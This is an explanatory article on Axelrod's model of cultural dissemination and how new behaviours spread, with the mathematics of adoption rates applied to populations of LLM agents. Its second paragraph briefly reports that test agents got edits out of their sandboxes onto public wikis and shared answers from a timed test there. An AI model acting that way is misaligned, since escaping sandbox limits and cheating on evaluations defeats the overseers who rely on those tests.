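# Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination and the spread of new behaviour among AI agents

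## Axelrod's model and why it is applied to AI agents

Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination is a computer simulation in which agents copy habits from their neighbours, more often from those who already resemble them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, built it to explain why people do not all end up the same even though they become more alike whenever they interact. Tilles and Fontanari (2015), in *Diffusion of innovations in Axelrod's model*, used the same rule to study what determines whether a new behaviour spreads from one agent to the rest of a population, how fast it spreads, and how far.

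That question now arises for AI agents too. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found that a few small German wikis accepted edits from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which the tests ran. The agents began to leave each other questions and answers from a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the complete record of those edits in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Nobody had told the agents what to call themselves, yet only 6 percent of the pieces in their usernames were new; the rest had appeared in earlier names. If 20 percent of the last thirty names contained the word "Scout", about 20 percent of newcomers used it in theirs. Labels that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth round of a task, spread in much the same way.

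### The rule

Axelrod uses "culture" for anything people can pick up from one another, from language and dress to technical standards. In the model, an agent's culture is a list of F features, and on each feature the agent has one of q possible traits. For instance, belt colour could be a feature, and each colour a trait. With five features and ten traits per feature, a culture can be written as five digits, such as 82330. The similarity of two agents is the share of features on which they have the same trait.

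In the standard set-up, 100 agents occupy a 10 by 10 grid and never move. Each deals only with the agents directly north, east, south and west of it, so an agent on the edge has three neighbours and one in a corner has two. Every agent starts with random traits. The simulation then repeats two steps:

1. Pick an agent at random, and pick one of its neighbours at random.
2. With probability equal to their similarity, let the two interact. An interaction means choosing at random one feature on which they differ and giving the first agent the neighbour's trait on that feature.

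The model makes the chance of interaction equal to similarity, which builds in homophily, the tendency of similar agents to interact more often. Copying represents social influence. Only the agent picked first can change. Axelrod chose this rule so that agents on the edge, who have fewer neighbours, are as likely to change as those in the middle.

Axelrod's example starts with an agent on the northern edge with culture 82330, whose southern neighbour has 67730. They agree on the fourth and fifth features, so their similarity is 40 percent and so is their chance of interacting. If they interact and the first feature is chosen at random, the agent's 8 changes to its neighbour's 6. The agent's culture is now 62330, and the pair's similarity rises to 60 percent, which makes their next interaction more likely. Any particular change of this kind is rare. The simulation must pick this agent (1 chance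 in 100), this neighbour (1 in 3), an interaction (2 in 5) and this feature (1 in 3), so the change happens in one event in 2,250.

The same copy also removes the leading 8, the only trait that 82330 shared with 87254, its western neighbour in Axelrod's starting grid. Their similarity is now zero, so they cannot interact again until one of them copies a matching trait from another agent. Every interaction makes two agents more similar, but it can make one of them less similar to a third.

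### When the copying stops

Two neighbours who agree on some features and differ on others can still change, because they have some chance of interacting and something left to copy. Neighbours with identical cultures may interact but have nothing to copy, and neighbours with no trait in common never interact. The grid therefore stops changing only when every pair of neighbours is either identical or different on every feature.

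The model always reaches a final state, in which no further change is possible. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* shows this by treating the grid as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The number of states is finite, and from each there is at least one route to a final state, so the process must eventually reach one. With 100 agents, five features and ten traits per feature, there are 10^500 possible states, which is why Axelrod used simulation rather than algebra to find out which final states are likely.

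In his sample run with those settings, most neighbours began with at most one feature in common. After 20,000 events, small regions of identical agents had appeared, some with four or five agents. After 80,000 events, four regions remained. The largest had 91 agents, and a region of four agents differed from it on only one feature. By event 81,000, the larger region had absorbed the smaller one. Of the three regions left, those that bordered each other had no features in common, so the run ended.

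Axelrod also tracked what he called zones, which are sets of agents linked by a chain of neighbours who each share at least one trait with the next. At 40,000 events, well before the end of the run, the grid still held dozens of regions but already had the three zones that would become the three final cultures. A trait can't spread beyond its zone while the zone's borders hold, so the zone gives a first rough limit on how far a new behaviour can spread.

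The number of final regions depends a good deal on chance. In 100 runs from different random starts, the median was three, but 14 percent of runs ended with a single culture and 10 percent with more than six regions.

### Features unite, traits divide

Axelrod then varied the number of features (F) and the number of traits per feature (q), and ran the model ten times for each combination. The table gives the average number of regions left at the end. The percentage in brackets is the chance that two neighbours start with nothing in common, which is (1 − 1/q)^F.

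| Features | 5 traits each | 10 traits each | 15 traits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 (33%) | 3.2 (59%) | 20.0 (71%) |
| 10 | 1.0 (11%) | 1.0 (35%) | 1.4 (50%) |
| 15 | 1.0 (4%) | 1.0 (21%) | 1.2 (36%) |

More traits per feature increase the number of cultural regions that remain, but more features reduce it. With five features, going from 5 to 10 to 15 traits raises the number of regions from one to about three and then to about twenty. Two agents need only one matching feature to start interacting. Each extra feature gives them another chance of a match, while each extra trait makes a match on any given feature less likely. Across the nine cells, the number of regions never falls as the chance that two neighbours start out unable to interact rises, but the relation is far from proportional. With five features and ten traits, more than half of neighbouring pairs start out unable to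 interact, yet the grid ends with only about three regions, because traits arriving from elsewhere keep creating matches between neighbours who had nothing in common.

That reconnection also explains the result that surprised Axelrod most. With five features and fifteen traits, the number of final regions rises with the size of the grid up to about 23 on a 12 by 12 grid, then falls to about six at 50 by 50 and two at 100 by 100. Large grids take much longer to settle, even when events are counted per agent, and in that time nearly every border can dissolve. A second team programmed the model independently and confirmed the key results. The one relevant study Axelrod could find, on languages in the Solomon Islands, did not show this decline, as the number of languages rose steadily with island size. He attributed the discrepancy to two factors the model ignores: languages drift apart by themselves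 on large islands, and larger islands have more varied environments.

Fewer cultural regions remained when agents had more neighbours. Averaged over the nine combinations in the table, 3.4 regions remained when each agent had four neighbours, 2.5 when it had eight and 1.5 when it had twelve. Axelrod applied this result to electronic communication, which was then new. He expected random links between people to make them converge, but if people chose contacts who already resembled them, he expected stronger agreement within groups and stronger division between them.

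In Axelrod's model, when two neighbouring cultures differ on one feature, the smaller region is also more likely to vanish. Agents on either side copy across the border, which moves at random and has less far to go before the smaller region disappears. A rare practice can therefore die out without being any worse than the common one. This applies most strongly to a behaviour that a single agent has just begun, so its failure to spread is weak evidence that it was a bad idea.

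### What an LLM agent is, and how one copies another

A large language model (LLM) is a network trained on a very large body of text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the network with smaller rounds of training. An agent's base model is the trained network it runs on, and many agents can share one.

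Ordinary software around a language model turns it into an agent. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness. It sends the model a text, carries out any action the model's answer calls for, adds the outcome to the text and calls the model again, until the task is complete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan towards goals and carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents.

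The model itself retains no information from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Everything the agent is to take into account must be in that prompt. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this limited input the context, as is usual. The harness fills it with the agent's standing instructions, the recent course of the task and anything it fetches from memory, which here means notes stored outside the model. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), likewise distinguishes the temporary context from the agent's lasting configuration, which consists of weights, instructions, memory, tools and control software.

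One LLM agent can copy another in two ways, which the formula separates. In the first, an agent reads what another has written, and that text becomes part of p. The model is unchanged, and the influence lasts only as long as the text stays in the context or in a memory the harness can fetch it from. The wiki agents copied each other this way. None of them could remember anything after its test run, and an agent's first and last edits were usually about two hours apart. The pages stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted them, so conventions passed between agents that never ran at the same time.

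The alternative is to train the model on another agent's outputs, which changes f. The most common form is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher", usually a larger model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable students with as few as 1,000 examples. The student stores what it learns in its weights, so every agent that runs on it has the learned behaviour from the first call.

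There is some reason to expect a simple copying model to work well for AI agents. Axelrod's agents have no goals and do not weigh drawbacks; they only adapt to their neighbours, and critics can fairly object that people are not like that. However, De Marzo and colleagues reproduced how often the wiki agents used each name piece with a model in which newcomers either copy a recent piece or, 7 percent of the time, invent one. The model leaves out quality, prestige and purpose, so its success supports treating LLM agents as copiers. Because it also leaves out similarity, it does not support the particular way Axelrod's agents copy. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) and *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran Axelrod's grid with language models, and both found his mixture of local agreement and lasting diversity.

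### What the model takes for granted

In *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*, a note written before the article appeared, Axelrod (1995) discussed more than a dozen possible additions to the model. Several of them correspond to places where LLM agents may depart from the model's rule. The predictions about new behaviours depend on six assumptions.

- Traits are discrete and lasting. An agent has exactly one of q alternatives on each feature and keeps it until it copies another. Axelrod considered adding "drift", in which traits change spontaneously. For an LLM agent the difficulty starts earlier: a username piece is easy to code as a trait, a degree of caution is not, and a behaviour that exists only in the context disappears with it.

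- Similarity gates influence. Agents with nothing in common never affect each other, and the more alike two agents are, the more often they interact. Axelrod mentions the reverse possibility, that people from very different cultures exaggerate their differences when they meet.

- Influence comes from one neighbour at a time. The active agent never looks around to see how many others have a trait. An LLM agent that opens a wiki page may have the work of thirty predecessors in its context at once, which is closer to the case Axelrod called broadcasting, where one message reaches everybody.

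- Traits are interchangeable, and agents copy them faithfully. A 6 is as easy to take over as an 8, and it arrives as a 6. Axelrod's counterexample was numerals: users of Roman numbers switch to Arabic ones far more readily than the other way round. The wiki agents had preferences of their own as well. Those that saw only "confirmed" on a page still wrote it in capitals 14 percent of the time, which De Marzo and colleagues read as the model's own habit showing through.

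- Each copy changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Some practices make sense only together, and Axelrod wondered whether such "packages" could spread as well as single traits do. Training raises the issue in a sharper form, since the weights it changes are the ones that produce all of a model's other behaviour.

- A new trait has a single origin. This one comes from Tilles and Fontanari, who place one innovator in the population, with a trait nobody else has and which it never gives up. Agents that share a base model and face the same task might well hit on the same new behaviour separately, and a count of adopters would then rise without any of them having copied another.

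## Whether a new trait spreads, and how fast it starts

Every trait in Axelrod's runs is present from the start. Tilles and Fontanari add a new one, the innovation. If the traits on each feature are numbered 1 to q, the innovation is trait q + 1 on one feature of one agent, the innovator. All other traits in the population are random, including those on the innovator's remaining F − 1 features. The innovator copies its neighbours as every other agent does, except that the simulation skips any change that would remove its innovation.

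An adopter is any other agent that currently has the new trait. Adopters can lose the trait by copying an older one from a neighbour, so their number can fall. One unit of time is N events, where N is the number of agents, so each agent gets on average one chance to change per unit.

Since no trait is better than another, whether the innovation takes over depends mainly on F, q and the network.

### The two regimes

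In Axelrod's runs, the number of final regions rose with the number of traits per feature, q. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani (2000) found in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence* that this rise is sudden on large grids. They simulated grids of up to 150 by 150 agents and recorded how much of the grid the largest region covered at the end. With ten features, it covered almost everything until q reached a certain threshold, and then its share collapsed, more steeply on larger grids. The consensus regime is the range below the threshold, where one culture takes over the population or a large fixed share of it. The fragmented regime is the range above it, where the population freezes into many small cultures that have nothing in common with their neighbours.

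The divide is sharp in individual runs. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003), in *Nonequilibrium transitions in complex networks*, ran the model 32 times for each value of q on a 100 by 100 grid with ten features. Below q = 50, a single culture filled nearly the whole grid in every run. Above 60, even the largest region was very small. Between those values, some runs ended with one dominant culture and others with only small regions. Reia, Campos and Fontanari (2026), in *Revisiting the non-equilibrium phase transitions of the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, found the same split with three features, and showed that averaging over many runs hides it. Near the threshold, the average number of adopters may therefore be one that hardly any run produces, because it combines near-total successes with failures.

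Tilles and Fontanari work mostly with three features. With that number, the consensus regime exists only for q = 2 on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, but extends to q = 15 on a square lattice. Barbosa and Fontanari (2009), in *Culture-area relation in Axelrod's model for culture dissemination*, located the lattice threshold by counting cultures on larger and larger grids. The count eventually fell towards one for q below 16, but for q of 16 or more it rose towards the maximum of q^3, which is 4,096 cultures at q = 16. Both thresholds apply to populations of unlimited size. On the 200 by 200 lattice that Tilles and Fontanari simulated, the population still looked fragmented at q = 15.

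Thresholds from different papers are not always comparable. Castellano and colleagues drew the starting traits from a Poisson distribution, which makes some traits more common than others and turns q into an average. For ten features, they found a threshold of about 300, while Klemm and colleagues, who made all traits equally likely, found one of about 55.

### Why a ring fragments so easily

On a ring, a trait can spread only from one neighbour to the next, so a single pair of neighbours with nothing in common blocks every trait coming from that side. On a square lattice, traits can go around such a pair.

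Mathematicians have made this precise by tracking disagreements instead of traits. They place a marker on the link between two neighbours for each feature on which the neighbours differ. When an agent copies its left neighbour on a feature, the marker for that feature on its left disappears. If the agent had agreed with its right neighbour on that feature, a marker appears on its right, so the disagreement has in effect moved one step. If there was already a marker for that feature on the right, the two collide.

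With two traits per feature, both markers vanish in a collision, because two agents who each disagree with a third must agree with each other. Lanchier and Schweinsberg (2011), in *Consensus in the two-state Axelrod model*, used this to prove that an infinite line of agents with q = 2 tends to consensus for any number of features. With three or more traits, the outer two agents may also differ from each other, and then one marker survives the collision. Disagreements last longer, and some links keep all F markers permanently. Lanchier and Scarlatos (2013), in *Fixation in the one-dimensional Axelrod model*, called such a link a blockade and proved that blockades survive whenever F is at most about 0.567q. For three features, their exact condition covers q = 5 and above. The evidence that q = 3 and q = 4 also fragment comes from simulation.

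Vilone, Vespignani and Castellano (2002) give a simpler estimate in *Ordering phase transition in the one-dimensional Axelrod model*. They assumed that colliding disagreements vanish with probability 1/(q − 1) and ignored any spatial pattern, which puts the threshold on a ring at q = F. For ten features, that estimate is 10, but the threshold in their simulations was about 7, so the estimate predicts consensus over too wide a range of q.

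### A rule of thumb for the threshold

The effects of F and q depend largely on the chance that two agents share at least one trait at the start, which is 1 − (1 − 1/q)^F. In *Erdős-Rényi phase transition in the Axelrod model on complete graphs*, Pinto and Balenzuela (2020) plotted the size of the largest group against this chance for agents on a square lattice. The curves for different values of F coincided.

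The thresholds above fit this well. The chance that two neighbours can interact at the start is 17.6 percent with three features and q = 16, and 16.8 percent with ten features and q = 55. On a square lattice, a large population therefore reaches consensus if more than about one neighbouring pair in six can do so. For five features, the threshold is about q = 25 to 28. Axelrod's settings of five features with ten or fifteen traits are well inside the consensus regime. The regions left on his small grid were an effect of its size, which agrees with his finding that most of them disappeared on larger grids.

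Other networks need far less initial similarity. Klemm and colleagues replaced some of the links on a square lattice with links to random distant agents, and the threshold rose. In networks with hubs (agents with very many links), it grew with population size as N^0.39, so for any given q a large enough population reaches consensus. But when the network also had tight local clusters, the threshold fell back to about 10 for ten features. Pinto and Balenzuela found that the threshold also grows with the population when every agent can interact with every other. If there are many features, it is enough that each agent can initially interact with about one other. Agents that all read and write the same wiki pages are closer to this arrangement than to a ring, so it is harder to explain fragmentation among them by a shortage of common traits alone.

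### Why an innovation can stay near its innovator

Tilles and Fontanari simulated a ring in the fragmented regime, with three features and three traits. The number of adopters first grew in proportion to time, then levelled off. It reached the same level on rings of 1,600 and 12,800 agents because the innovation stopped spreading before it reached the extra agents.

A new trait stops spreading at the borders around the innovator, where neighbours have nothing in common. A border opens only if a matching trait arrives from elsewhere, which requires agents elsewhere to still be changing. Castellano and colleagues tracked this change by counting active links, which join neighbours who agree on some features and differ on others. These links disappear within a limited time in the fragmented regime, whatever the size of the grid, but last for a time proportional to the number of agents in the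 consensus regime. For many intermediate values of q, the number of active links dropped almost to zero and then recovered. An innovation that seems to have stalled may therefore spread again if a border opens.

These borders are permanent only as long as no trait ever changes at random, a condition that matters a good deal for language models.

The innovator also begins at a slight disadvantage because nobody shares its new trait, which leaves only F − 1 features on which it can match a neighbour. With five features and ten possible traits per feature, the chance that it has nothing in common with a given neighbour is 0.9^4, or 66 percent, compared with 59 percent for an ordinary pair. An innovator with four neighbours has a 19 percent chance of being unable to interact with any of them at first.

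### The starting rate, step by step

Let v be the average number of adopters that the innovation gains per unit of time at the beginning. In a single event, the innovation can spread only if the simulation picks one of the innovator's neighbours as the agent that may change, and then picks the innovator as the agent to copy from. The chance of this is 1/N, and there are N events in a unit of time, so the rate does not depend on N.

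Suppose the neighbour and the innovator share m of the F − 1 features other than the innovation. The rest of the calculation needs these chances:

- The chance of sharing exactly m features is C(F−1, m) × (1/q)^m × (1 − 1/q)^(F−1−m), where C(F−1, m) is the number of ways to choose m features out of F − 1. This is the binomial distribution, because each feature matches independently with chance 1/q.
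- The chance that the two interact is their similarity, m/F.
- The chance that the neighbour then copies the innovation is 1/(F − m), because the two differ on F − m features and the rule picks one of them at random.

Multiplying the three and adding up over m, from 1 to F − 1, gives

v = Σ C(F−1, m) × (1/q)^m × (1 − 1/q)^(F−1−m) × m/F × 1/(F − m).

The sum simplifies because C(F−1, m) × m/(F − m) equals C(F−1, m−1). With F = 5 and m = 2, for instance, 6 × 2/3 is 4, which is the number of ways to choose one feature out of four. So

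v = (1/F) × Σ C(F−1, m−1) × (1/q)^m × (1 − 1/q)^(F−1−m).

Now write j for m − 1, and take the factor (1/q)/(1 − 1/q), which is 1/(q − 1), out of the sum:

v = 1/((q − 1)F) × Σ C(F−1, j) × (1/q)^j × (1 − 1/q)^(F−1−j), with j from 0 to F − 2.

These are the terms of a complete binomial distribution except the last, j = F − 1, which is q^(1−F). A complete distribution adds up to 1, so this sum is 1 − q^(1−F), and

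v = (1 − q^(1−F)) / ((q − 1)F).

With three features and two traits, v is (1 − 1/4)/3 = 0.25. With Axelrod's five features and ten traits, it is 0.9999/45, or about 0.022. A population of 100 agents gains one new adopter every 400 events on average at the first rate, and every 4,500 at the second. The next table shows where the 0.022 comes from.

| Other features shared | Chance of this | Chance of interacting | Chance of copying the innovation | Contribution to v |
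|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 29.16% | 1/5 | 1/4 | 0.01458 |
| 2 | 4.86% | 2/5 | 1/3 | 0.00648 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3/5 | 1/2 | 0.00108 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4/5 | 1 | 0.00008 |

A neighbour that shares all four other features with the innovator is sixteen times as likely to adopt the new trait as one that shares only one (0.8 against 0.05). It interacts with the innovator four times as often, and the new trait is the only one left for it to copy. But such neighbours are so rare in a random population that they account for almost no early adoption. Most early adoption comes from neighbours that have little in common with the innovator.

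Tilles and Fontanari's simulations agreed with the formula. They used a ring of 25,600 agents with eight features and between two and eleven traits, and ran each setting 100 million times. The derivation covers only the first event. They observed in the simulations that the number of adopters keeps growing at this constant rate for a while, but did not prove it for Axelrod's model.

The starting rate, v, is a poor guide to how far an innovation will spread. On a ring with three features and three traits, v is 0.148, yet the innovation remains confined. With eight features and six traits, v is about a sixth as much, 0.025, and the innovation takes over. On a square lattice with three features, the threshold lies between q = 15 and q = 16, but v falls only from 0.024 to 0.022. The starting rate depends on the innovator's immediate neighbours, while the final reach depends on whether borders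 open throughout the population. How the innovation grows in between depends on the network.

### Why the number of neighbours cancels out

In the formula, an innovator with forty neighbours does not find its first adopter any sooner than one with two. If every agent has K neighbours, the chance that the simulation picks one of the innovator's neighbours is K/N, and the chance that this neighbour then picks the innovator is 1/K. The product is 1/N for any K, because having more neighbours adds potential adopters but makes each one proportionately less likely to pick the innovator.

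Tilles and Fontanari take the result to hold for any network, but the cancellation requires the innovator's neighbours to have as many neighbours as the innovator does. In a star of 100 agents, one agent is in the centre and the other 99 are linked only to it. If the central agent is the innovator, the others can copy only from it, and the starting rate is 99v. If an outer agent is the innovator, the central agent picks it only one time in 99, and the rate is v/99. The rate averaged over all the innovator's possible positions is exactly v, as it is in any network where every agent has a neighbour. The formula therefore works for an innovator in a random position, but it can be badly wrong for one in a particular position, such as an agent that coordinates the work of all the others.

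### Agents that start out nearly identical

Tilles and Fontanari assume a population with random traits. LLM agents that run on the same base model with the same instructions may be close to the opposite extreme, where all agents agree on everything except the innovation. Tilles and Fontanari do not cover this case, but their reasoning extends to it easily.

If all other features match, m is F − 1 for every neighbour. The chance of interacting is (F − 1)/F. The innovation is the only difference left, so an interaction always passes it on. The starting rate is therefore

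v = (F − 1)/F,

which is 0.8 for five features. That is 36 times the value for a random start with ten traits per feature. A factor of 10 comes from more frequent interaction, and the remaining 3.6 from the absence of other differences to copy. The rate is also close to that of the voter model, in which agents always copy the neighbour they pick and v is 1.

The figure of 36 depends on how finely one divides behaviour into features and traits, since the ratio is roughly (F − 1)(q − 1). With three features and two traits per feature, it would be only 2.7. The calculation also assumes that two agents with the same base model and instructions have the same trait on every feature except the innovation.

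Real copies are less uniform than that. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, found that a model often repeats itself when it answers the same open-ended question several times. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured this in 13 languages using cosine similarity, which scores how close two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a 1. Answers from the same model averaged 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of the homogeneity reported in 2025 arises because the texts answer the same question, although some remains after allowing for this. This affects the ranking of the three averages less, since models and people answered the same questions. But a cosine similarity of 0.857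 does not mean that two copies match on 86 percent of their features, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026), groups of ten agents repeatedly chose among ten nonsense labels, trying to match a partner. In some groups, all ten agents ran on the same model and saw no record of earlier choices. At the end of those runs, two agents had the same label 21 to 26 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 10 percent expected from random choice. Shared weights and instructions thus made agents more alike, but far from identical, on a convention with no right answer. When the agents could see their recent interactions, groups of every model tested reached full agreement at least briefly in all runs.

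In intermediate cases, if each of the other features matches with chance p, independently of the rest, the starting rate v for five features is (p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4)/5. This gives the random-start value when p is 0.1 and the identical-agent value of 0.8 when p is 1. If copies of a model matched on every feature as often as they did on these labels, about a quarter of the time, v would be 0.066, three times the random-start rate and a twelfth of the rate for identical agents. Agents probably agree more often on matters that their training or instructions settle, so 0.8 is best treated as an upper limit.

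One could also count the base model as a single feature, on which all agents agree, and leave the others random. With five features in total and ten traits on each of the others, v rises only to 0.078, but the final outcome changes much more. No two neighbours can ever differ on everything, so no border can freeze, and in any finite connected population the only possible final state is one in which everybody has adopted the innovation. Lanchier and Scarlatos note that an infinite line likewise never freezes if all agents agree on one feature, whatever F and q are. A researcher who lists "runs on the same base model" among the features therefore rules out fragmentation before looking at any behaviour. This choice is justified only if sharing a model keeps agents open to one another's influence when they differ in everything else.

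## The shape of the adoption curve

The starting rate v describes only the first few adoptions. Later the innovation meets agents who have changed, and its growth may speed up, slow down or stop. Pineda, Reia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cultural heterogeneity constrains diffusion of innovations* that data on real innovations mostly record this growth over time. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described the typical adoption curve as S-shaped. Few people adopt at first, then adoption takes off, and it levels off as non-adopters run out. Tilles and Fontanari found that Axelrod's model produces such a curve only under certain conditions.

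### The last stage is a voter model

In the consensus regime, a population with an innovator takes much longer to settle than one without. Tilles and Fontanari saw in their simulations that the agents first come to agree on every feature except the one with the innovation, and that this last feature takes up most of the run. Whichever trait gets ahead on any other feature can take over the whole population, but no old trait can win for good on this one because the innovator keeps reintroducing the new trait.

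By then, only the innovation and one old trait are left on that feature. Two neighbours either agree on everything or differ only on that feature. If they differ, a meeting leads to copying with probability (F − 1)/F, the same probability as among agents that start out nearly identical.

This is almost the voter model, in which agents always copy the neighbour they pick. The innovator is a committed agent (physicists say "zealot"), one that never changes its trait. The two models differ only in speed. With five features, four in five meetings between agents who differ lead to copying in Axelrod's model, so a change that takes eight units of time in the voter model takes ten in Axelrod's.

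The number of traits per feature, q, no longer matters at this stage. On a ring with eight features, the starting rate is five times as high for q = 2 as for q = 6, but the curves for all values of q from 2 to 6 later merge.

### Growth on a ring and on a square lattice

Most copying in the voter stage has no net effect. Take an adopter and a neighbour without the innovation, neither of them the innovator. If all agents have equally many neighbours, each of the two is as likely to copy the other, so on average the innovation gains nothing. Only the innovator upsets this balance, since its neighbours can take the innovation from it but cannot make it give the innovation up. The average number of adopters therefore grows, per unit of time, by

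(F − 1)/F × the share of the innovator's neighbours that lack the innovation.

Growth slows down as adopters surround the innovator, because they have nothing left to copy from it.

On a ring, the adopters form an unbroken stretch around the innovator. Each end of the stretch is as likely to move inwards as outwards, except that it cannot move past the innovator. It behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. Tilles and Fontanari solved the voter model on a ring exactly. The number of adopters is at first equal to t and later proportional to t^(1/2). After adjusting the speed for Axelrod's model, they obtained

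adopters ≈ √(8(F − 1)t / (πF))

for large t. With five features this is about 1.43 √t, or roughly 140 adopters after 10,000 units of time and 1,400 after a million. Physicists call such growth diffusive.

Simulations on a ring of 6,400 agents agreed well with the formula for four to eight features, but not for three. Tilles and Fontanari estimate that with three features the predicted growth would become visible only on much larger rings and after more than 10^12 units of time, when each agent would have had a trillion chances to change. For a real population, the early linear growth and the transition from it may matter more than the long-run growth law.

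In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia proved that the number of agents won over by one zealot in the voter model grows as t^(1/2) on a line, as t/ln t on a square lattice, and in proportion to t on lattices of three or more dimensions. Tilles and Fontanari conjecture that the t/ln t law also holds for Axelrod's model on a square lattice. Their simulations of 40,000 agents fit this law, with late growth slightly slower than linear.

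They call growth on the square lattice sub-diffusive, although it is faster than on the ring. After a million units of time, ignoring constant factors, t/ln t is about 72,000 for the lattice and t^(1/2) is 1,000 for the ring. The term compares growth with plain diffusion in the same number of dimensions. On both networks, the innovation reaches a distance proportional to t^(1/2). On the ring, adopters fill a fixed proportion of that distance, so their number also grows as t^(1/2). On the lattice, the distance is the radius of an area proportional to t, but adopters fill a shrinking share of that area, so their number falls short of growth proportional to t by a factor of ln t.

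Individual agents on the lattice are also very slow to adopt the behaviour. By Mobilia's formula, an agent with an even chance of being an adopter after 10,000 units of time has a three-in-four chance only after tens of millions.

Tracing a trait back to its source helps explain why dimension matters. The textbook *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems* (2017) uses this method for the voter model. Each agent got its trait from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on. This chain of sources is a random walk through the network, and the agent is an adopter if the walk has reached the innovator. On a line or a square lattice, a random walk is certain to reach any given point eventually, so the innovator's neighbours all tend to become adopters and growth slows. In three or more dimensions, some walks never reach the innovator, so a fixed share of its neighbours lacks the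 innovation at any time and growth stays linear.

### Growth on random graphs

Tilles and Fontanari also used random graphs, networks in which agents are linked at random. They started from a ring in which every agent had K links and moved one end of each link to a random agent. The number of neighbours therefore stays K on average, and the innovator keeps at least K/2 links.

With K = 2, the number of adopters grew as about t^0.68 for three or more features, whatever the value of q, and as about t^0.60 for two features. The innovation thus spreads faster over random links than on a ring, but a network with only as many links as agents has few loops and many bottlenecks. It may also be split into separate pieces, in which case the innovation can't leave the piece where it started. With K above 2, growth was linear whenever the innovation succeeded.

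| Network | Late growth in a very large population | Time until everyone has adopted, for N agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | t^(1/2) | proportional to N² |
| Random graph, K = 2 | t^0.68 (t^0.60 for two features) | may never happen |
| Square lattice | t/ln t | proportional to N ln N |
| Random graph, K above 2 | t | proportional to N |

The times for the ring and the square lattice are Mobilia's results for the voter model. The time for random graphs comes from Tilles and Fontanari's simulations with K = 40, three features and two traits, in which full adoption took about 3.7N units of time.

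### What an S-curve requires

The growth laws apply to populations of unlimited size, where the number of adopters never levels off. In a finite population it must, which gives the upper half of an S. The lower half is harder to obtain. Tilles and Fontanari argue as follows:

1. At the start the curve rises with slope v, on every network they studied.
2. At the end its slope is zero.
3. A curve whose slope falls steadily from v to zero satisfies both conditions and is not an S.
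4. For an S, the slope must at some point be greater than v. Since it changes smoothly, there must be a stage in which adopters increase faster than linearly.

Such a stage was rare in their simulations. On a ring it was too slight to see on ordinary axes. On a square lattice it appeared only near the threshold between the two regimes, and on random graphs with K = 2 it did not appear at all. Clear S-curves appeared on random graphs of 800 agents with K = 40 and three features, if q was not too small. On these graphs, adoption took off at around 100 adopters, after about 1,000 units of time.

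Tilles and Fontanari describe this as a trade-off between K and q. A large q keeps the initial rate low, and a large K is needed for the later acceleration. They do not derive the trade-off, but the balance described above suggests an explanation. It holds from the beginning of a run, because two agents who differ on the innovation have the same similarity, and the same number of differences, whichever of them copies. If all agents have equally many neighbours, the slope of the average adoption curve is therefore always the product of two quantities:

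- the share of the innovator's neighbours that lack the innovation
- the average chance that such a neighbour copies the innovation when it picks the innovator.

The share starts at 1 and falls, while the chance starts at v and rises towards (F − 1)/F as agents become more alike. An S-curve appears if the chance rises well before the share falls.

With three features, the chance can rise from 0.25 to 0.67 if q is 2, but from 0.0026 to 0.67 if q is 128, so adoption can accelerate far more when q is large. K determines how long the share stays high. On a ring, the innovator's two neighbours adopt first, and growth slows almost at once. On a random graph with K = 40, the innovator's neighbours adopt only slightly sooner than other agents, and the share stays near 1 until the innovation is common.

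By the same reasoning, the slope never exceeds (F − 1)/F, so the innovation gains on average less than one adopter per unit of time, however large the population is. With 800 agents and three features, average adoption cannot reach 100% before 1,200 units of time, by which point each agent has had about 1,200 chances to change. If most agents in an AI population adopt a behaviour after only a few contacts each, they are not copying the way Axelrod's agents do. They may prefer the new behaviour, keep it once they have it, or have come up with it independently.

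### Identical agents who can all reach one another

If agents agree on everything except the innovation and any agent can copy any other, as on a shared message board, a short calculation gives the whole adoption curve. This calculation does not come from Tilles and Fontanari.

Let A be the number of adopters among N agents, one of which is the innovator, and let R = N − 1 − A be the number without the innovation. Write c for (F − 1)/F, the chance that two agents who differ interact. In a single event:

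- The innovation gains an adopter if the simulation picks one of the R agents without it, that agent picks one of the A + 1 agents with it, and the two interact. The chance is R/N × (A + 1)/(N − 1) × c.
- The innovation loses an adopter if the simulation picks one of the A adopters, that adopter picks one of the R agents without the innovation, and the two interact. The chance is A/N × R/(N − 1) × c.

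Subtracting the loss from the gain removes every term that contains A × R, and what remains is cR/(N(N − 1)). A unit of time has N events, so on average

dA/dt = c(N − 1 − A)/(N − 1).

Starting from no adopters, the solution is

A(t) = (N − 1)(1 − exp(−ct/(N − 1))).

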